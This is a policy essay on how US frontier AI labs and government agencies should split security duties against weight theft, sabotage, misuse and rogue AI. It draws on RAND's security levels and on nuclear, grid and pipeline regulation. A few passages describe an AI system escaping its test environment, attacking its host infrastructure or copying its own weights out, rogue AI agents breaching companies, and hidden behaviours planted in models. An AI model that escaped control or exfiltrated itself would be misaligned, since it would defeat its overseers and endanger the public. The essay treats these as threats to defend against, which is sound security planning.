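# Dividing responsibility for catastrophic AI security between AI companies and the state

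## What has to be protected, from whom, and who is available to do it

A handful of private companies, known in the field as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. The labs' models write software, work through hard technical problems and act with growing independence on real computer systems. These abilities make the models valuable to their owners, attractive to foreign intelligence services and potentially very destructive.

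The United States, at least, has not settled who should defend privately owned AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, drawn up with the help of more than twenty specialists. One gap it lists is the lack of any clear government commitment to protect these systems or respond to an attack on them.

The defence consists of many security functions, such as vetting staff, guarding a data centre, tracing an intruder and deciding whether to retaliate against a foreign state. Any division of responsibility has to put each function in one of three classes. A firm-owned function is one the company can carry out without the state. A function shared under clearance requires the government to work with company staff who are cleared to handle classified information. A state-only function requires powers or knowledge that no company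 can have.

### Four catastrophes

Theft is the most familiar danger, and a lab has two things worth stealing. One is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains their value by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost, by RAND's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief with the weights pays only the running cost and avoids any restrictions and monitoring the lab had placed on the model's use.

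The other target is the lab's algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Better methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which for language models fell by half about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Insights are much harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most important are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

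Stolen weights also give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. That person can, however, apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival that had obtained it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved each model it trained afterwards.

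An attacker might also sabotage a model without stealing it, by poisoning the training data, planting a hidden behaviour in the finished model or damaging the data centre during a training run. Undetected sabotage, unlike theft, may lead a lab to sell a corrupted model. Gekker and colleagues point out that an organisation can now use one model for customer service, software development and decision-making, so a single fault can spread to all three.

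Someone can misuse a model for mass harm without breaking in. The attacker may be a paying customer, or anyone with an internet connection if the lab has published the weights. RAND named cyberattacks and biotechnology as the areas of concern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap, so a small team could make a public model considerably more capable than it was at release. Once the weights are public, guarding any one copy is pointless, and the decision that protects against misuse is the earlier one about whether to release them.

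In the last catastrophe, the AI system itself is the intruder. Labs test their models in closed environments, and a capable enough model may escape or attack the computers that host it. Gekker and colleagues treat this as a security problem in its own right and call for threat models of AI systems that attack their own infrastructure. The threat is no longer hypothetical. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the White House completed its testing framework only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. An escape could also become a theft if the system copied its own weights to a machine outside the lab.

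### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

How much protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system at each level can probably withstand.

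| Attacker class | Typical attackers | People and time for one operation | Budget for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: probably stops amateurs |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: probably stops most opportunistic professionals |
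| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: probably stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups at their routine work | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: probably stops most routine state operations |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: might plausibly stop most top-priority state operations |

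The budgets are for a single operation, and they understate the danger from states. A state that has already spent decades building tools and access can launch its next attack for far less than those cost to build. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. So the choice between SL4 and SL5 rests largely on a guess about whether some government wants a particular lab's weights badly enough to make stealing them one of its few top-priority operations.

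RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending well against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures differ. An employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service fits this classification less well, since that person has an insider's access and a state's resources.

RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart the matching attackers. It says only that a system at SL5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them, so even meeting SL5 falls some way short of a guarantee.

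Security levels also apply to particular assets, not to whole companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab might sensibly protect its weights at SL4 and its algorithmic insights at SL2 if it judged the weights the more likely target. A lab that says it "is at SL3" therefore reveals little unless it also says which assets it protects at that level.

The scale dates from 2024 and is still the common reference in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to insights, Gekker and colleagues use it to estimate how long labs will need to become secure, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for data centres that meet SL5. RAND researchers contributed to all of this work, so it is weaker evidence of wide adoption than it first looks. Still, people from the security company Palo Alto Networks and the AI safety group Redwood Research co-wrote the Gekker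 agenda, and no rival scale has a comparable following.

The scale measures only protection against theft. RAND deliberately left out sabotage, misuse of a model through its ordinary interface, and what to do after a theft. A lab at SL5 could still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. The attacker classes, with their headcounts and budgets, also have no obvious place for an AI system that attacks from inside. The analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and RAND warned that security would be much harder for a lab in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against targets at home.

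### The companies and agencies

The labs own the weights, employ the researchers and decide what to release, but much of the hardware belongs to cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google (which is also a lab). These companies run data centres where labs train and operate models, and they guard the buildings and maintain the machines. Renting from them gives a lab a good deal of basic protection, though RAND considers this enough only for the lowest of its security levels.

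The government body closest to the models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models with the labs' consent. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". That month ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called the centre tiny and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

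The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps owners of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure defend their networks. It mostly advises private companies and has little power to order them to do anything.

The FBI investigates break-ins and hunts foreign spies inside the United States, and unlike a company, it can obtain search warrants and make arrests. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it can sometimes watch a hostile hacking team's work from the team's side. Its AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, advises industry on protecting AI systems. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, investigates the backgrounds of people who need a personnel clearance. It also oversees companies with a facility clearance, which allows a firm and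 its premises to handle classified material.

The Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design America's nuclear weapons, have long experience of guarding nuclear material and weapons secrets. Gekker and colleagues regard them as a natural starting point for secure computing sites that AI companies could share. The laboratories already work with the AI industry on science. The Genesis Mission, which the White House dates to November 2025 in *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, joins fifteen federal agencies with companies, universities and the laboratories. The existing partnerships have not centred on protecting frontier models, which is a different job.

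Since October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has been responsible for coordinating all this. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the group, and he and the group report to the president and the chief of staff. The other members named in the article come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The list may be incomplete, but it includes nobody from the FBI, CISA or the Department of Energy. The announcement came days after President Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

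Britain organises its agencies differently. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on computer security. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service MI5, advises on buildings and staff. Because both advisory bodies are part of intelligence services, the people who write their guidance for companies can consult colleagues who read secret intelligence reports.

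### Private assets, state attackers, secret knowledge

None of these bodies alone can solve the central problem in the American arrangement. Private companies have the weights, the staff and the technical understanding, but the most dangerous attackers are states, and most knowledge of how those states operate is classified.

Older partnerships between government and industry give limited guidance for AI security. In the traditional cases, Gekker and colleagues observe, the government was the main developer of the technology and could set security requirements from the start. Frontier AI, however, developed with private funding, and the government became involved after the labs had settled how they work.

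Secrecy about attacks makes the labs' own security planning worse. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that studies published incidents therefore sees few of the cases most relevant to it, so even a careful lab will tend to spend too little on security or spend on the wrong things.

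Companies also have less financial incentive to add each further layer of protection, because each costs more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the public. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 in two to three years on private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. These estimates call for some caution because several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments and could profit if others adopted the recommendations. They disclose this conflict in the paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion, expecting that some measures at the top two levels may be out of reach without government help.

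The state would not necessarily do the whole job better. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies. The government also lacks the labs' detailed knowledge of where the weights go in a working day, which engineers need access to them and what ordinary network traffic looks like. An agency that took over a lab's defence would have to learn most of that from the lab's own staff.

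## How nuclear power, electricity and other infrastructure divide the work

The United States already relies on private companies to protect infrastructure the whole country depends on. Companies own most of its power lines, pipelines, banks and nuclear reactors, and since 1998 the government has worked with them on security through a mostly voluntary partnership organised by industry. Some industries also have binding security rules. The nuclear rules are the most useful model for AI because they state where a company's duty to defend itself ends.

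### The sector partnership

President Clinton started the partnership in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63. He listed industries whose failure would hurt the country, such as banking, electric power and water supply, and gave each one a lead federal agency. Each agency had to find a representative of its industry and draw up a protection plan with them. Clinton also encouraged companies to form information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), member-run bodies that share threat information within an industry. George W. Bush reissued the scheme in 2003, after Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 of February 2013 set the number of sectors at sixteen.

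The president designates each critical infrastructure sector and names a sector risk management agency, the department responsible for its security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), infrastructure is critical if its "incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health, a test that has hardly changed over the years. The fact sheet *National Security Memorandum* lists DHS as the lead for the chemical, communications and dams sectors, among others, and the Department of Defense as the lead for arms makers. The companies in a sector form a coordinating council and choose its members themselves. Federal, state and local agencies with a stake in the sector form a matching government council, and the two councils meet to compare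 threats and plan. Companies don't have to join, and the lead department can't give them orders unless another law grants it that power.

President Biden tried to toughen this in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the sixteen sectors, made CISA the national coordinator, and called for minimum security requirements. ASIS International's *U.S. Homeland Security Launches New Critical Infrastructure Security Guidance* quotes CISA as saying that the emphasis on minimum requirements was consistent with the National Cyber Strategy, which "recognizes the limits of a voluntary approach". CISA also began a list of systemically important entities, the operators whose failure would cascade nationally, so that federal help could go to them first. Less than a year later, President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22, and *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*,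 from the law firm Crowell & Moring, considered it unclear whether the requirements would survive.

The councils needed legal protection to talk frankly. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 normally requires a group that gives a federal agency collective advice to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records, and no utility wants to describe its weak points in public. In 2006 DHS used an exemption in its founding law to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which allowed companies and officials to meet in private.

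The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites a presidential order to shrink the bureaucracy. The same notice ended the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, on which the heads of leading AI companies had sat, so the AI companies and the older industries lost their forums at the same time. The sector councils could still exist, but their members no longer had the exemption. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported that experts feared companies would share less intelligence, and the law firm Hogan Lovells described CISA's efforts to keep some coordination going without the council.

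CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, took more than a year. The DHS filing, as quoted in Smart Cities Dive, describes forums where intelligence, law enforcement and other officials can review threats and discuss vulnerabilities with infrastructure owners. CyberScoop's *Sources* had reported that the new body would handle liability differently from CIPAC. It is less clear whether ANCHOR-CI is fully running. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 2 July 2026 that CISA had established it, but twelve days later the trade press was still carrying an article titled *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). Anyone planning to put AI companies into such a forum should first check which legal protections apply there.

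As of August 2026, AI was not a designated critical infrastructure sector, though an advocacy group had called for it to become one (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Some labs' work fits inside the existing information technology sector, which CISA leads. The legal test fits AI awkwardly because it concerns incapacity or destruction, and a lab suffers neither when a spy copies its model weights. The test better covers the danger that hospitals or utilities come to depend on a model that then fails. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI use in critical infrastructure is growing faster than anyone's ability to guard against the risks.

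The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has mostly found that the lead agencies do not do their job very well. In 2022 it found that the agencies for three of the sixteen sectors knew how many companies had adopted the government's main voluntary cybersecurity framework, those for four had started to find out, and those for the other nine had not begun. In January 2024 GAO examined four sectors exposed to ransomware and found that none of their lead agencies had fully established how widely companies used the recommended defences. That December it reviewed the assessments each lead agency had been required to make of the risks of AI use in its sector, and found that none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. These audits show what the agencies knew rather than how safe the sectors were, but an agency that doesn't know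 who has followed its advice will struggle to tell whether the advice works.

CISA, the coordinating agency, has also lost roughly a third of its staff under President Trump and has cut back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay 2026). Some companies have stopped waiting for the government and are organizing themselves. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller 2026) describes the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

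### Nuclear power and the enemy of the state

The division of security responsibility in nuclear power began with a licensing dispute in Florida. In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing, arguing that Cuba might bomb the plant during its decades of operation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, told its hearing board not to consider the subject, and in September 1967 it made this practice a formal rule. Siegel challenged both the permits and the rule in the D.C. Circuit and lost (*Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, 1968).

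The Commission had given three reasons for its position. A civilian company could not predict an enemy attack or design a plant to withstand a modern arsenal. Defending the country was by long tradition the military's job, and all citizens shared the cost. Much of the information a company would need was classified, and in any case unsuitable for a public hearing. The judges were persuaded. In their view, Congress expected an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", and requiring more would have stifled civilian nuclear power. But they decided only that the Commission was allowed to take this position, and their ruling left Congress free to change the rule.

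The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) is still in force as section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations. Under it, an applicant need not provide design features or other measures specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". On its face, this exemption is broad, since a terrorist group might count as such an enemy. The rule covers attacks and destructive acts but does not mention theft.

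A separate rule, section 73.1, sets out the design basis threat, the strongest attacker that a plant's own defences must be able to defeat. eCFR's *Purpose and scope* describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may come in several groups through several entrances, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. An employee may help them, either actively or only by passing on information. The operator must also be ready for a vehicle bomb on land or water and for a cyber attack. Reactors must withstand sabotage on this scale, and plants that handle bomb-usable material must also prevent its theft.

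Much of this list dates from after September 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed tougher requirements by order in April 2003. In 2005 Congress told it to consider twelve factors in revising the design basis threat, and the resulting rule took effect in April 2007. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) responds to hundreds of public comments, many of them about where the plant's responsibility ends and the state's begins. These responses are the closest thing in American regulation to a theory of how to divide that responsibility.

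Several commenters asked whether al-Qaeda was an "enemy of the state" that operators did not have to defend against. The NRC replied that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who they are or who sent them. At most, operators must defend against the largest force "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Private guards generally have only weapons available to civilians, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to require a defence that needs military weapons. The NRC could not lower this limit on economic grounds, because the courts had barred it from considering cost when it decides what protection is adequate.

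The two sides can split responsibility for a single danger, as they do with hijacked aircraft. The NRC left stopping a plane to airport and airline security, but made plant operators responsible for dealing with the consequences. A further rule in 2009 required operators to have strategies for limiting fires and procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

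Some commenters wanted federal guards at the plants. The NRC had no authority to provide them and opposed the idea anyway, because having two sets of staff under two commands might make a plant less safe in an emergency. Others asked for a clear line between the operator's responsibility and the government's. The NRC called such a line "neither possible nor desirable" and preferred plans in which guards, police and federal agencies support one another. This leaves a gap in even the clearest existing division of labour. An operator knows exactly how strong an attacker it has to prepare for. If a stronger one arrives, the NRC expects the guards to keep fighting, though less effectively, but its rule cannot commit any outside force to arrive in a given strength by a given time.

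The arrangement does deal well with the secrecy problem that the Commission raised in 1967. The public rule is general, and details such as specific weapons are in separate documents, based largely on intelligence, that are open only to people with a clearance and a need to know. The NRC has reviewed the threat with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979, and it can update the documents without writing a new regulation. Some commenters objected that this amounted to secret rulemaking, because the industry's lobby group saw the drafts and the public did not. The NRC replied that the public text contained every binding requirement.

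### Mock attacks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards at nuclear plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock assault team with laser-tag equipment tries to reach and "destroy" enough machinery to damage the reactor. Before 2001, each site had an exercise about every eight years. The agency moved to a three-year cycle by late 2004, and in 2005 Congress required an exercise at least every three years. The law, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, also requires the agency to limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results.

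Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, recounts the history of these exercises in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998, he writes, the agency had tested 57 of 68 plants, and at 27 of those tested (47 percent) the guards failed to stop a simulated meltdown, even though the operators knew the test was coming and had strengthened their defences. The industry pressed the NRC to cancel the programme, which it did that summer, and then to let plants run the exercises themselves. A leak to the press and then the 2001 attacks reversed the decision. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at five to ten percent of plants a year.

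That is a large improvement, and independent testing is probably part of the reason, though tougher rules and more guards arrived in the same years. The improvement may not last. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' decision in April 2026 that, after the current three-year cycle, the agency would only observe one exercise that each plant conducts for itself. The agency's staff had recommended a much smaller change, with two exercises and a larger role for plants in writing the scenarios, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the Commission defends the wider inspection changes as a sharper focus on what matters most, at about half the previous resources.

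Lyman calls the move legally dubious. The statute requires the NRC to conduct evaluations that "include force-on-force exercises" but does not specify who must supply the attackers, so the agency has an argument that the move is legal. Letting a plant pick its own opponents is harder to reconcile with the duty to limit conflicts of interest.

Operators' duties may also shrink. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed to drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site and to cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Plants could rely on police for part of their armed response, or for all of it with the Commission's approval. The agency estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, and it expects the remaining performance goals to keep plants as safe as before. If the rule becomes final, police could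 take over work that operators have done themselves since 2001.

### Electricity, pipelines and chemical plants

A blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in response Congress made the electricity industry's voluntary reliability standards compulsory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes the standards. Teams drawn largely from the industry draft each one, the industry votes on it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself.

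NERC's security standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), and FERC approved the first mandatory set in 2008. Utilities sort their control systems by how badly losing them would hurt the grid, then apply the strictest measures to the most important. The measures include background checks on staff, restricted network access and recovery plans. Auditors check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover the high-voltage grid but largely leave out the local wires that reach homes.

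NERC's cyber standards do not specify an attacker that a utility must be able to defeat. A utility passes its audit by showing that it has the required controls, and auditors do not test those controls with mock attacks. This is cheaper than the nuclear approach and easier to apply to hundreds of companies, but it provides less evidence of whether a determined state would succeed. Since 2015, the Secretary of Energy has also been able to order utilities to take specific steps once the president declares a grid security emergency.

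The federal government had only guidelines for pipeline security until a ransomware attack led it to impose requirements. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. GAO found in 2018 that the number of staff in the TSA's pipeline office had ranged from one to fourteen over the previous decade. At least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had told the TSA that they had no critical facilities. In May 2021 a ransomware gang broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

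Within three weeks, the TSA ordered the main operators to report cyber incidents within twelve hours and to appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time. A second directive that July prescribed detailed technical measures. Operators complained that many of these measures did not suit industrial equipment, and a year later the TSA rewrote the directive to specify outcomes and let companies choose how to achieve them. The agency did not propose a permanent regulation until November 2024, so for years the duties rested on temporary directives that it had to keep renewing.

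Chemical plants, by contrast, lost their federal security programme. Congress authorised it for high-risk sites in 2006, and it came to cover some 3,200 of them. Each site wrote its own plan to meet performance goals that DHS had set, and federal inspectors checked the plan against the site. Congress let the law expire in July 2023, so the inspections lost their legal force and DHS stopped checking the names of plant workers against the federal terrorist watchlist. The end of the watchlist checks was the more serious loss, because a careful company can maintain its fences and cameras without a law but has no access to the watchlist.

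### How much of this carries over to AI

The three arguments from 1967 for leaving enemy attack to the state apply to frontier labs to different degrees. A civilian company still cannot withstand everything a hostile state could do. Gekker and colleagues expect labs to reach the second-highest security level with private funding but to need the national security agencies for the highest. Secrecy is still a problem, though companies can base their plans on classified threat descriptions, as cleared staff at nuclear plants have done for years.

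Only the argument about the military fails when applied to AI. The air force defends the sky over Florida whether or not a utility asks it to, but no agency defends a lab's servers from attacks over the internet in the same way. If Congress copied section 50.13 into an AI law, labs would have no duty to defend against the attackers most likely to want their weights, and nobody else would be doing it.

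The NRC's later approach, which judges attackers by capability, avoids that problem. It also avoids rewarding a lab for blaming a foreign government. Under an enemy-of-the-state exemption, a breached lab would have a strong incentive to do so, and investigators often need months to establish who was behind an intrusion. RAND's five attacker classes could play roughly the same role for labs as the design basis threat does for reactors. A regulator might require a lab to protect its weights against the fourth class, the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and make defending against the fifth a joint task for the lab and the state. The classes would first need to be extended to cover sabotage and an AI system that attacks from inside.

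The analogy between infrastructure and AI is weakest when attackers copy a model's weights. Attackers at a reactor have to hold their ground long enough to wreck it, so guards who only delay them give outside help a chance to arrive. Attackers can send a copy of a model's weights out over a network, and no response force can then bring it back. Fear of retaliation also protects every reactor in the country, because bombing one is an act of war. Copying files is espionage, which governments do to one another all the time and seldom answer with force.

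The theft of bomb-grade material from a fuel plant is a closer comparison to the theft of model weights, but it is easier to handle. The plant can find the loss when it checks its stock, and the thief still has to build a weapon. Stealing weights leaves the originals in place, and a state with enough chips can run its copy almost at once. Most of the useful help the government can give an AI lab therefore has to come before a break-in, as warnings, vetting and help with design. Government help afterwards, which nuclear planning leaves most vague, is much less useful.

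Speed is a problem for all of these regimes. The NRC took nineteen months after September 2001 to issue its orders and about four more years to turn them into a rule. FERC told NERC in January 2023 to require monitoring inside the most important grid networks, approved a standard in June 2025, and gave utilities until 2028 or later to comply. A lab may replace its main model several times in that period and change how it stores and serves the weights each time. Detailed technical rules would probably be out of date when they took effect, as the TSA's first pipeline measures partly were. The nuclear approach, which combines a short general rule with a classified threat description that officials can revise on their own, looks much better suited to AI. The TSA took three weeks to issue its directive, which shows that an agency that already has the legal power can act quickly.

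The small number of frontier labs makes it easier for government to work with them. Sector councils exist partly because no department can talk to thousands of water companies, but a department could meet the security chiefs of the leading labs in a single room, and giving security clearances to a few dozen people is cheap by government standards. The electricity industry's method of writing standards would work badly for the labs, however. NERC ballots draw on a large industry whose members mostly do not compete for the same customers. If three or four rival labs voted on their own obligations, they could easily settle on whatever the least careful of them already does, and they would also run into antitrust law.

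That suggests a government body should define the threat that companies must defend against and test their defences, as the NRC did for reactors. By 2001, however, the NRC had been reviewing threats for more than two decades, had inspectors at every plant and could withhold licences. CAISI, the closest equivalent for AI, has no licensing power and has never been responsible for testing how well a lab guards its models.

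## A procedure for deciding who should own each security function

The nuclear rules mainly set how strong an attacker a plant's own guards must be able to defeat. Security at a frontier lab involves many different jobs, and the right division of responsibility may differ from one to the next. A lab can secure its own servers, for example, but it cannot arrest a spy. The division therefore has to start from a list of security functions, ten of which cover most of the work, and a set of questions to ask about each one.

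| Function | What the work involves |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems | Limiting who and what can reach the weights, code and training machines |
| Vetting staff | Checking people before they get sensitive access, and again while they have it |
| Threat intelligence | Learning who is planning attacks and how they operate |
| Testing defences | Sending friendly attackers to find out whether the protection works |
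| Watching for misuse | Spotting customers who use a model to prepare an attack or a weapon |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Measuring whether a model could cause mass harm or help someone else to |
| Deciding on release | Choosing whether, when and to whom a model becomes available |
| Containing incidents | Stopping a theft, sabotage or escape and limiting the damage |
| Attributing and punishing attacks | Establishing who was behind an attack and imposing a cost on them |
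| Paying | Meeting the cost of the other nine |

Paying belongs on the list, though it is not a security job in itself, because whoever pays for a function has a lot of influence over how well anyone performs it.

### Six questions, in order

The questions about legal power, secrecy and access come first because they determine who can do the work. The later questions, about money, speed and accountability, are about how well a possible owner would do it. Whether a company would spend enough on a function matters only if the company is legally allowed to perform it.

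1. Does the work need a legal power that only the state has? The government cannot hand search warrants, arrests or sanctions to a company by contract. American computer crime law also generally forbids a company to break into an attacker's machines, even to delete its own stolen files. Work that needs such a power is state-only.

2. Does it need secret knowledge? *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that private companies may lack the information to protect model weights alone. If the government can give that information to cleared employees, the function can be shared. If the secret is too sensitive even for them, the work stays with the state.

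3. Does it need access that only the lab has? The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security problems, making models resist manipulation and monitoring how customers use them. A function of this kind cannot be state-only, short of the government taking over the lab.

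4. Would a firm spend enough on it unprompted? Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, argue that companies lack the commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country. A lack of incentive does not by itself move a job to the state. It means that the state may have to require the work or help pay for it, and there are several ways to do either.

5. How fast must someone do it? If the answer is minutes, the decision has to rest with people who are already at the controls, or with software that they have set up. The government's contribution must then reach them beforehand.

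6. Whom can the public hold to account for it? Customers and victims can sue a company, and voters can remove a government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* takes the position that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, which is notable coming from a company that those rules would bind. Ball would attach duties to the company instead of to a particular model, because labs update their models almost weekly.

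Given these answers, assigning the functions is fairly mechanical. A function is state-only if it needs a state power or a secret that the state cannot pass on. It is shared under clearance if it needs both the firm's access and secret information that cleared staff may see. Every other function is firm-owned, even if the firm would spend too little on it or the state sets a minimum standard.

Many functions should be split because the company is better placed to do one part and the state another. In vetting, for example, an employer can check a candidate's references and work history but cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has contacted them. If vetting were assigned as a single job, either the state would do all of it or the company would have to guess about foreign contact, which matters most.

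### Watching customers and punishing spies

Misuse monitoring is fairly easy to assign to the company. Customers can agree to monitoring in the terms of service, so the company needs no special legal power, whereas an agency would generally need a warrant to read the same conversations. Secret information helps a little, since an intelligence service may know which technical problem is holding up a weapons programme and could tell the company what to look for, but the company can catch much of the misuse without it.

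The lab should monitor how customers use its model, because it controls the service through which they reach the model and can see requests that nobody outside can. The exception is a model whose weights the lab has published. Copies then run on machines that the lab has no connection to, and Ball notes that monitoring is often infeasible for the developer. No other party can take over the monitoring.

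The lab has mixed motives for spending on security. A scandal would hurt it, but the victims of an attack bear most of the loss, and the lab loses revenue each time it wrongly blocks a customer. Ball's own proposal could further weaken the motive to spend, because developers who accept oversight from government-authorised private bodies would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers do. The scheme then depends on those bodies demanding at least as much care as the fear of a lawsuit would have produced.

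The remaining answers also support lab ownership. A dangerous exchange may be over in minutes, so software has to catch it, and if the software fails, it is clear which lab is to blame. The lab should therefore own misuse monitoring, and there is a good case for the state to set a minimum standard.

The procedure assigns attributing and punishing attacks to the state, because sanctions, indictments and retaliation need state power. The evidence is also often secret. A lab has little beyond the traces left on its own machines, while an intelligence agency can compare those traces with intercepted messages. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove its case in public.

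The state needs the lab's records of the intrusion, so the lab should preserve them and hand them over, and the state should decide who was responsible and how to respond. A lab would have little reason to pay for the state's part, because deterring a foreign government protects the lab's rivals just as much. Speed matters less here, since a sanction that comes six months late can still discourage the next attack.

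The president and Congress would be accountable for a failure, but Gekker and colleagues found that no US government office is currently responsible for extending deterrence policy to attacks on AI. So the procedure can show that a function belongs to the state without ensuring that anyone in the state performs it.

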